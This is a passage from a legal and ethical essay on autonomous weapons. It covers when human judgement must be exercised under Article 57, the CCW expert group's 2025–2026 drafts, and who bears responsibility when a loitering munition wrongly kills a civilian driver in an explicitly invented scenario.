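However, the premise does not settle when that person must judge. Norway and Israel both refer to human judgement, but Norway wants people to reassess when circumstances change. Israel told the expert group that people might exercise judgement in designing the weapon, setting its operating limits, planning the mission and activating it, and that IHL does not require a human determination for each use. But an officer who configures the drone at ten cannot take account of villagers who appear at ten past eleven.

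McFarland's approach allows the reply that the people who set up a weapon can prepare for change. They can shorten the search, or program the drone to break off if it detects anyone on foot near a carrier. This reply holds as long as the designers foresaw the relevant changes and the software recognises them. Whether advance judgement is lawful therefore depends largely on the facts about each weapon and place, and cannot be decided from the general principle that the law addresses people.

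### Weighing harm before the facts are known

The Australian Human Rights Commission considers it "arguably impossible" for AI to comply with the rule on proportionality, however far the technology develops, because AI cannot understand the intrinsic value of human life.

Defenders of advance judgement can answer that the officer weighed the harm before launch, so the machine does not have to weigh anything. The Commission's objection then matters only if somebody has to weigh the harm again after launch, which depends on how much the harm could vary from one strike to another.

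Suppose that strikes on a certain type of vehicle kill half a civilian on average. Every other strike might kill one person, or 79 strikes out of 80 might kill nobody and one, beside a crowded bus, might kill 40. An officer who weighs only the average will treat these cases alike. But a person who could see the bus would call off that strike, save 40 lives and still destroy 79 vehicles. Where no strike kills more than one person, checking again before each strike would usually change much less.

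It is therefore safest to make the judgement in advance when even the worst plausible strike would not be excessive. Where the worst case would be excessive, the designers can program the weapon to hold fire near people, though it would then fail to attack some lawful targets. Such a rule is a human judgement made in advance, and a machine can follow it without understanding the value of life. This weakens the Commission's claim that compliance is impossible whatever the technology.

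The Commission's point about surrender is harder to answer. The Protocol forbids attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves, and the Commission doubts that autonomous weapons could recognise them. An officer cannot judge at 10:00 whether a soldier will surrender at 11:19. Unless the software can reliably recognise a surrender, the planners have to keep the weapon away from people or make sure someone sees them before it attacks.

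### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive, the military version of a patient's instructions for future care, would require commanders to reason about hypothetical situations, understand probabilities and know the conditions in which the system stops. The directive would also have to cover failures to act. Devitt asks, for example, whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens.

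Devitt uses the medical comparison to judge whether a directive is valid. Doctors give less weight to a patient's instructions if the patient was badly informed or discussed them only once. Similarly, Devitt argues that a commander who is given partial information to suit someone else's agenda has not made a free decision and cannot bear full moral responsibility for it. A directive that relied on a misleading test report would be invalid by this standard, even if the commander had signed every page.

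Devitt acknowledges that commanders, unlike patients, are not deciding about their own bodies, but replies that they still risk legal responsibility for what happens and lasting moral distress. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not amount to consent from the civilians, whom Article 57 protects whether or not a commander has planned conscientiously.

Devitt also cites medical research finding that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even good conversations cannot cover every combination of illnesses and treatments. Devitt argues that commanders planning for a confused battlefield should take this evidence seriously, but adds that machines may be easier to plan for, because designers can restrict a machine's functions and the machine will not change its mind about the agreement.

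The machine's strict adherence to its directive is also the proposal's main legal weakness. Article 57 requires attackers to stop when the facts turn out to be different, and a drone following its directive may be unable to. Medical practice offers a better model, since patients who are still able to decide can revoke their instructions. A military directive could likewise expire after a short time and name someone who can withdraw it. It would then be good evidence that the commander took precautions before launch, and would allow further precautions afterwards.

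### A predictable weapon in a changing place

Advance judgement also depends on people being able to foresee what a weapon will do. Singapore told the expert group that the law requires an expectation, not perfect prediction. That is right, but predicting how a weapon will generally behave is different from predicting what will happen in a particular attack. Testers may know that a weapon will misidentify about 12 of every 1,000 targets without knowing which 12. A simple contact mine predictably explodes when a ship touches it, but the person who lays it cannot predict which ship that will be. Better software may reduce the 12 errors, but it will not enable an officer at ten o'clock to foresee who will be standing on the road at twenty past eleven.

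In an earlier draft, the expert group asked states to ensure that a weapon's effects were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use. In the December 2025 version, it asked instead that those people be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects. Human Rights Watch called for the old wording to be restored in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). The new wording is closer to Article 57, which concerns expected harm, but the old wording would have done more to ensure that commanders knew why they expected a weapon to behave well. A commander who knows only that a weapon has always behaved well has little basis for judging how it will behave in an unfamiliar place.

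Rain Liivoja told the parliamentary inquiry that existing law is a sufficient foundation, and wrote a 2026 paper on predictability for the special issue that Assaad and colleagues edited. Predictability matters to that position because existing law can govern these weapons only if the people it binds can foresee what the weapons will do. Where they cannot, the prohibition on indiscriminate attacks may already rule out the launch. The December draft would have made this explicit by prohibiting use when people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as IHL requires.

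In the same special issue, Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze consider ways to ensure human control and judgement across the whole life cycle of military AI. Australia's list of stages has a similar scope. Assaad and colleagues explain in their introduction that early stages matter for later judgement because AI can change which options people see, how quickly they must decide and what opportunities they have to intervene. An officer at the launcher may therefore have less freedom to judge than their formal role implies.

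Britain warned the expert group that concentrating on one point in the life cycle could miss important forms of governance. The warning is fair, but control across the life cycle includes control after launch. The December draft called for human judgement and control over a weapon's use and effects, and separately for human judgement and control across its life cycle. A state therefore could not obviously meet the first requirement by pointing to design and testing alone.

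### From a ship at sea to a street in a town

A warship under missile attack far from land is about the easiest case for advance judgement. A missile that appears 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second will arrive in about 83 seconds, and a gun with a range of two kilometres has less than seven seconds to stop it. The missile has nobody aboard and cannot surrender. Unless an aircraft is nearby, a person is unlikely to learn anything in that time that would change the legal assessment. Article 57 still requires "all reasonable precautions" at sea and in the air, so the crew should know the local air traffic before they switch the gun to automatic. Without that knowledge, they could shoot down an aircraft by mistake, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns.

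A weapon that searches a town for armed people is among the hardest cases. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting, so a man may regain it in the time it takes him to put down a rifle and walk away.

| Case | What may change after activation | What people can judge beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's defence against missiles in open sea | Very little, apart from aircraft entering the area | Nearly everything, for as long as the threat lasts |
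| Troop carriers on a rural road | Civilians may gather, or a crew may surrender | The type of target, and its likely surroundings for a short time |
| Military vehicles in a town | Crowds and traffic may change from minute to minute | The type of target, but rarely the harm around it |
| Armed people in a town | Their legal status may change, as well as everything around them | Very little about any particular person |

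The ICRC asked the expert group to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A tank will probably still be a military objective when the weapon arrives, whereas a house that soldiers are using as a headquarters may no longer be one. The restriction would make advance verification much more reliable, but it would do less to protect people near the target.

Because so much depends on the setting, realistic examples may help states more than general principles. Delegates who disagree about "control" in general might still agree about a particular use. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists four workshops during the September session in which delegates could work through legal questions about particular uses of these weapons.

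### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The group's drafts gradually became less strict about human judgement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the draft said only that such judgement and control "is needed" and that states "should ensure" it. Human Rights Watch objected that a lack of human control no longer clearly led to a prohibition.

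The December draft listed fairly concrete measures. A human would assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command. Users would limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it would need a timely means of deactivation or a way to destroy or disable itself.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair had also moved the passage on human judgement and control from the part of the draft about existing IHL to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This affects the passage's legal force. If IHL already requires human control over a weapon's effects, as the ICRC maintains, Australia is bound regardless of the outcome in Geneva. A new requirement would bind nobody until states accepted it as law.

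At the September session the chair proposed that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. This proposal came close to accepting that a judgement at launch is enough. Pakistan warned that a state could satisfy the text by making this determination in good faith, however little it could constrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. Singapore replied that this implied constant control, which would be impossible against missiles that arrive within seconds. Israel thought the chair's wording was too strict, because states might read it as requiring a human determination in each use.

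States disagreed even about the order of the words. Israel thought that "human judgement and control" suggested continuous human control over the weapon. Pakistan feared that "control and human judgment" would suggest that a machine could control itself. The second wording prevailed.

The text that the group adopted on 4 September requires less of users than the December draft in one respect. Under the draft, states were to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The chair thought understanding was difficult to ensure, and changed the wording to require only that people be able to understand them. An officer could therefore launch a weapon without having understood it, provided that it could be understood.

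Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. It also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. States that regard advance judgement as sufficient can probably accept the text on that basis, while Norway can still rely on Article 57 for its view that circumstances may require reassessment.

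Australia did not say publicly which side it was on. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, it was "broadly supportive" of the chair's revised draft and considered it a firm basis for consensus. It saved its further comments on the human role for an informal meeting. Australia had been more open in 2020, and the Australian Human Rights Commission interprets the country's commentary from that year as resisting any requirement for a person to make "trigger-pull" decisions.

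### The Review Conference in November 2026

Supporters of a treaty accepted the September text as a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *A/RES/80/57* had already urged the treaty's parties to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that, a year earlier, 42 countries had been ready to negotiate from the group's draft.

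Before the November conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold reports that delegates argued during the week over whether a new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". The disagreement about advance judgement makes it difficult to separate clarifications from new rules. A duty to remain able to stop a weapon after launch would clarify the law for a state that already finds that duty in Article 57, but would be a new restriction for a state that does not.

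The compromise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 does not mention prohibitions or restrictions, and in the meantime each state will apply its own interpretation of Article 57. Australia could tell its commanders sooner, in its targeting doctrine, whether "attack" means the search or the strike, and how long after launch they must remain able to stop the attack.

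## Who is responsible when control is spread across many people

The family of the man in the crane truck will want to know who was responsible for his death, whatever the law required of the commander after launch. At least seven people contributed to the death. The rest of the story is invented, as are its figures.

The loitering weapon searched the valley for an hour to protect the rescue helicopters. The enemy had jammed its radio link. Before it entered service, testers had shown it 2,000 civilian trucks. It mistook ten for mobile radars, so the test report gave an error rate of 0.5%. Eight of those ten trucks had folded cranes, although the test included only 40 such trucks. Nobody noticed this pattern, because the test plan put all civilian trucks in one category. The commander's staff knew that builders were working on a bridge in the valley and that half the trucks on the road carried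 cranes, but they had no reason to think that cranes mattered.

The weapon therefore mistook 8 in 40 crane trucks (20%) but only 2 in 1,960 others (about 0.1%). If three trucks of each kind entered the valley in an hour, the expected number of wrong attacks was

3 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.001 ≈ 0.6,

and the chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.6), or about 45%. The commander had approved the search on the understanding that the chance was 3%.

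### From the minister to the operator

| Person | What they knew | Their duty | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The weapon would sometimes make mistakes | Set lawful aims and limits | Subordinates committed a crime, and the minister knew or disregarded clear information about it |
| Designer | Some vehicles look like radars | Meet the specification | The designer intentionally helped someone commit a crime |
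| Tester | The overall error rate | Follow the test plan and report honestly | As for the designer, for example by hiding bad results in order to help |
| Legal reviewer | The test report | Advise on lawful conditions of use | As for the designer, for example by approving a use in order to help an unlawful attack |
| Trainer | The report's main findings | Teach operators the weapon's limits | As for the designer, for example by teaching operators to attack civilians |
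| Commander | The traffic, the helicopters' route and the 3% estimate | Verify targets and take feasible precautions | The commander consciously took an unjustifiable risk of attacking civilians |
| Operator | The order and the weapon's settings | Check the settings and obey lawful orders | As for the commander, and the defence of superior orders does not apply |

The commander is the most obvious suspect. The offence of attacking civilians, section 268.35 in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026), does not specify a state of mind. The Attorney-General's Department's *5.6 Offences that do not specify fault elements* explains that, by default, prosecutors must then prove intention for an act and recklessness for its circumstances. They would probably have to show that the commander meant to direct an attack and was reckless about whether the target was civilian.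 For the separate crime of wilful killing, the Code expressly makes recklessness about the facts that protect the victim sufficient.

According to the Attorney-General's Department's *5.4 Recklessness*, a person is reckless only if they are consciously aware of a substantial risk and taking it is unjustifiable in the circumstances known to them. In the guide's example, a motorist who lights a cigarette while filling a car with petrol, without thinking of the danger, is probably not reckless about causing an explosion. The commander did think about the danger, but believed the risk was 3% and accepted it to protect the helicopters, which a court might well find justifiable. The true risk of 45% does not help the prosecutor, because the commander did not know about it.

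The International Criminal Court generally sets a higher threshold. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that Article 30 of the court's statute excludes recklessness. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, reports that the trial judges in the *Katanga* case required "virtual certainty" that a consequence would occur. They also treated the civilian status of the people attacked as part of the act. If an Australian court read section 268.35 in the same way, prosecutors would have to prove intention, and the lower Australian threshold would no longer apply to that offence.

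The operator also has the defence of superior orders. According to the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, a person who had to obey an order is not guilty of a war crime if they did not know the order was unlawful and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to search for enemy radars would hardly have looked unlawful.

People at the earlier stages are harder to prosecute. A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict, and the designer may have finished work years before the conflict began. McDougall describes research by Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack on whether programmers could be accessories under international law. They thought a successful prosecution unlikely, partly because the programmer would have to act for the purpose of helping the crime. An accessory is also liable only if someone else has committed a crime, and in this example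 nobody has. The provisions on commanders and other superiors also require a crime by someone else.

The law assigns responsibility more easily when somebody has plainly behaved badly. McDougall thinks a prosecutor could probably convict an operator who deliberately entered unlawful targets, or an official who kept using a weapon after it became apparent that its software attacked indiscriminately. The same commander could therefore be guilty of the second attack on a crane truck but not the first, if a report about cranes had arrived in between.

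### Many hands

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this difficulty in a 1980 article on public officials, *The Problem of Many Hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued that officials remain personally responsible for their own contributions, though ignorance or compulsion may excuse them. He was dissatisfied with two common solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the whole organisation.

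In the valley, ignorance excuses nearly everyone. The testers did not know where the ADF would use the weapon, and the commander's staff did not know that the test had grouped the trucks together. Either group could have prevented the attack with the other's information, but no one had told either group to ask for it. It is fair to say that the testers should have recorded what each truck was carrying, but this is much easier to see after a crane truck has burned. Before the attack, loads were one of many details that the test plan left out, along with the trucks' colour, age and number of axles.

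Thompson's approach also suggests examining whoever wrote the test plan or decided that planners would receive only an overall error rate. Responsibility for a failure between two stages may lie with the people who designed the connection between them. These people are not usually considered when assigning responsibility, and their mistake would often be an omission that no existing rule prohibited.

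### The responsibility gap

A different problem arises if nobody could have discovered the fault. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are normally responsible for a machine because they can control or predict what it does. When a machine learns and changes its behaviour in use, its makers and operators may lose that ability, and he argued that it is then unfair to hold them responsible. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He found no satisfactory way to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine for what a highly autonomous weapon does. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, so using such a weapon would be unethical.

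The crane truck case is mainly a problem of many hands, because better records would have revealed the fault. It would be closer to a responsibility gap if the weapon had retrained itself during the flight and started mistaking cranes for radars in a way no reasonable test could have predicted. Better procedures can reduce the problem of many hands, while a responsibility gap may require limits on what a weapon can learn after testing.

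*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, found significant hurdles to holding individuals accountable under both criminal and civil law. Some lawyers deny that there is any accountability gap. McDougall quotes Charles Dunlap and Tim McFarland, who argue in different ways that launching a weapon whose attacks nobody can adequately foresee or control is itself unlawful, so the person who launches it is responsible. Their argument covers the worst cases, but McDougall doubts that it covers them all, because no test is exhaustive. A commander could lawfully launch a well-tested weapon that then does something unexpected.

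Others accept that the gap exists but don't think it is new. A missile may malfunction and kill civilians, or an exhausted soldier may shoot the wrong person, without anyone committing a war crime. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship although no one acted intentionally or recklessly, and thinks nobody should be criminally liable. That is probably right, because imprisoning a careful commander for a mistake nobody could foresee would not give the victims' families justice.

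A third group would change the criminal law. Geoffrey Corn would hold officials who procure and field a weapon liable if its failures were objectively foreseeable. Neha Jain would hold the commander liable who authorises its use in an operation and should have known of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. These proposals have an advantage because senior officials see the total risk. An official who approves 200 searches at the original estimate of 3% each faces a 99.8% chance of at least one wrong attack, which is close to virtual certainty, although the risk from any single launch is far lower.

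Even so, knowing that some attacks will go wrong is different from choosing to attack civilians. Any air force that flies thousands of missions knows that some bombs will miss. McDougall also notes that Corn's and Jain's proposals depend on someone having been careless, so a gap remains if everyone took proper care. Hin-Yan Liu would close it by making it a crime to introduce autonomous weapons, but this would amount to banning them. McDougall, who represented Australia in negotiations on new crimes for the International Criminal Court, thinks states should decide whether to prohibit the weapons before deciding whom to punish. If unpunished deaths were a reason to ban the weapons, they would also be a reason to ban human soldiers.

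### What the parliamentary inquiry heard

The Australian Human Rights Commission raised this problem with the parliamentary inquiry in 2024. It said that programmers, manufacturers and sellers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy a weapon and political leaders might be liable, but that it was unclear which of them would be. It doubted that commanders would understand the software well enough to deserve criminal liability. The Commission warned that the result could be a "responsibility vacuum" that gives impunity for all uses of these weapons.

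Rain Liivoja gave the inquiry a different answer. He accepted that no individual might have the intent that criminal law requires, but said that "state responsibility kicks in" then, because the state decided to use the system. The subcommittee agreed, according to the Parliament of Australia.

Liivoja is right that Australia cannot escape its obligations by blaming software. But the Commission was asking which person would be responsible for a death, and neither Liivoja nor the subcommittee named one. "All uses" is also too strong, since an operator who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon against civilians commits a war crime like any other. The real dispute is about cases like the crane truck, where the subcommittee was satisfied that the state would be responsible and the Commission wanted a responsible person as well.

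### What the driver's family could get from the state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation "if the case demands", and is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do. A claimant would not need to prove that anyone acted with intent, or work out whether the tester or the commander made the decisive mistake. General international law also requires a state that has broken its obligations to stop the breach and make full reparation, which may include an acknowledgement or an apology as well as money.

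The family would probably find it hard to enforce any of this. A claim under international law ordinarily belongs to their government, which may be at war with Australia or uninterested in pursuing a claim over one driver's death. An international court could hear the case only if Australia had consented to its jurisdiction. If the family sued in Australia, the government could rely on *Shaw Savill*, a 1940 High Court decision that the armed forces owe no duty of care in active operations against an enemy. The government could still choose to pay them voluntarily.

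Liivoja's answer also has a gap, because a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation. If Australia did everything feasible to verify the target and the weapon still made a reasonable mistake, many lawyers would say that Australia broke no rule. The family of a man killed in the attack could then find that no individual was guilty and no state was responsible. Crootof's proposed "war torts" would make states answer for serious violations even when nobody is criminally liable. This would help where intent is hard to prove, but it would still require a violation. To cover every wrongful attack, a government would have to promise compensation whether or not it was at fault, much as some countries do for people injured by vaccines.

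### Putting names to the duties

The CCW's guiding principles state that human responsibility "should be considered across the entire life cycle" of a weapon. Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) argues that this adds little unless states also consider how autonomy could separate accountability from responsibility. A commander may be accountable for a weapon because of the chain of command, but not reasonably responsible for what it does, because the institution has allowed it too much freedom. Accountability and responsibility may also be spread across so many people that nobody really bears either.

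The commentary cites Australia's working paper as an example. It argues that Australia and Britain absorb the problem into a system of bureaucratic mechanisms and assert that they all work, without answering the central questions. This criticism is a little harsh, because some of those mechanisms, such as testing, do prevent deaths. But it is accurate about the valley, where every mechanism worked and no one had the job of asking about cranes.

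The system is easy to adopt because it mostly describes what a modern military already does. Sanders worries that, for the same reason, a military could adopt it superficially, without addressing the particular problems of autonomy. Sanders also worries that accountability may become diffuse when the system fails, because it covers the whole life of a weapon, and therefore wants responsibilities clearly defined across the system.

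Defence's policy of naming an Accountable Officer at each point in the life of an AI capability is a start, but a name alone would not have saved the driver. A useful assignment would also state what the person has to find out, whom they must tell and when they must refuse to proceed. For this weapon, it might look like this:

- The head of testing reports errors separately for each common type of civilian vehicle, and lists the types that the trials left out.
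- The legal reviewer turns any type with a high error rate into a condition of use, such as "not where crane trucks are common".
- The commander's chief planner compares the traffic in the search area with the vehicles in the trials, and signs that they are similar enough.
- The commander refuses or shortens the search if they are not, and reports the reason to the head of testing.

The third duty matters most because it requires somebody to compare the two pieces of information. Clear duties would also make it easier to hold people to account afterwards. A planner who skipped the comparison could face a disciplinary charge for negligence, and a commander who had read a warning about cranes could no longer claim not to have known about the risk. Officials might respond with defensive paperwork, or a junior officer might take the blame for a weapon that ministers wanted in a hurry. To guard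 against this, the people with these duties need enough time, information and authority to carry them out, and their superiors need a duty to provide all three.

Suppose everyone now does their job and the ADF keeps the weapon away from crane trucks. The weapon still mistakes about 0.1% of other trucks for targets. Over 200 searches with six trucks in each, we would expect 200 × 6 × 0.001 = 1.2 wrong attacks. Assigning duties prevents most of the deaths in this example, but somebody would probably still die even if everyone did their duty.

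### Whether a person should decide each killing

Some critics would object even if Australia also promised to admit every mistake and compensate every family, because no person would have decided to kill the particular people who died. Human Rights Watch, in an article addressed to Australia, argued that using weapons without meaningful human control effectively delegates life-and-death decisions to machines and "crosses a dangerous line".

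The objection applies even to a weapon that makes no mistakes. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because of the trousers. He later wrote that he had come to fight Fascists, but that a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. A perfectly accurate weapon programmed to attack enemy soldiers would have killed the man, and every official involved could have accounted for the decision.

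On this view, people who kill owe their targets more than a correct classification. Someone who understands what death means should consider the particular person and be free to hold back. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that decisions over life and death may require compassion and intuition, which humans might have and robots do not. Even careful designers and commanders cannot consider the man in the trench in advance, because they do not know he exists. They can program a weapon to spare anyone who surrenders, but that rule would not have protected Orwell's soldier, who was not surrendering.

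However, many people killed in war never receive this kind of attention from a human being. A gunner who fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away sees nobody. A hurried officer may approve a target by trusting the software's label, and it is hard to see how that approval respects the target. The Commission's submission also sets out the argument that machines act without fear, tiredness or a desire for revenge, all of which lead soldiers to kill people they should have spared. If an autonomous weapon killed far fewer civilians than soldiers would, insisting on soldiers for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, and it is hard to see how that would respect the additional people killed.

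This reply shows that human decisions often fall short of the ideal, but the ideal still has value. Hurried trials do not prove that defendants would be as well off without a judge. The reply weakens the case for rules that only require a human to press a button. If the objection is sound, it supports giving a person enough time and a clear enough view to decide against killing, at least when the weapon targets people and such a decision is possible. The objection gives almost no reason to oppose a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. The weapon in the valley is harder to classify because its official target was a type of vehicle that would normally have people inside.
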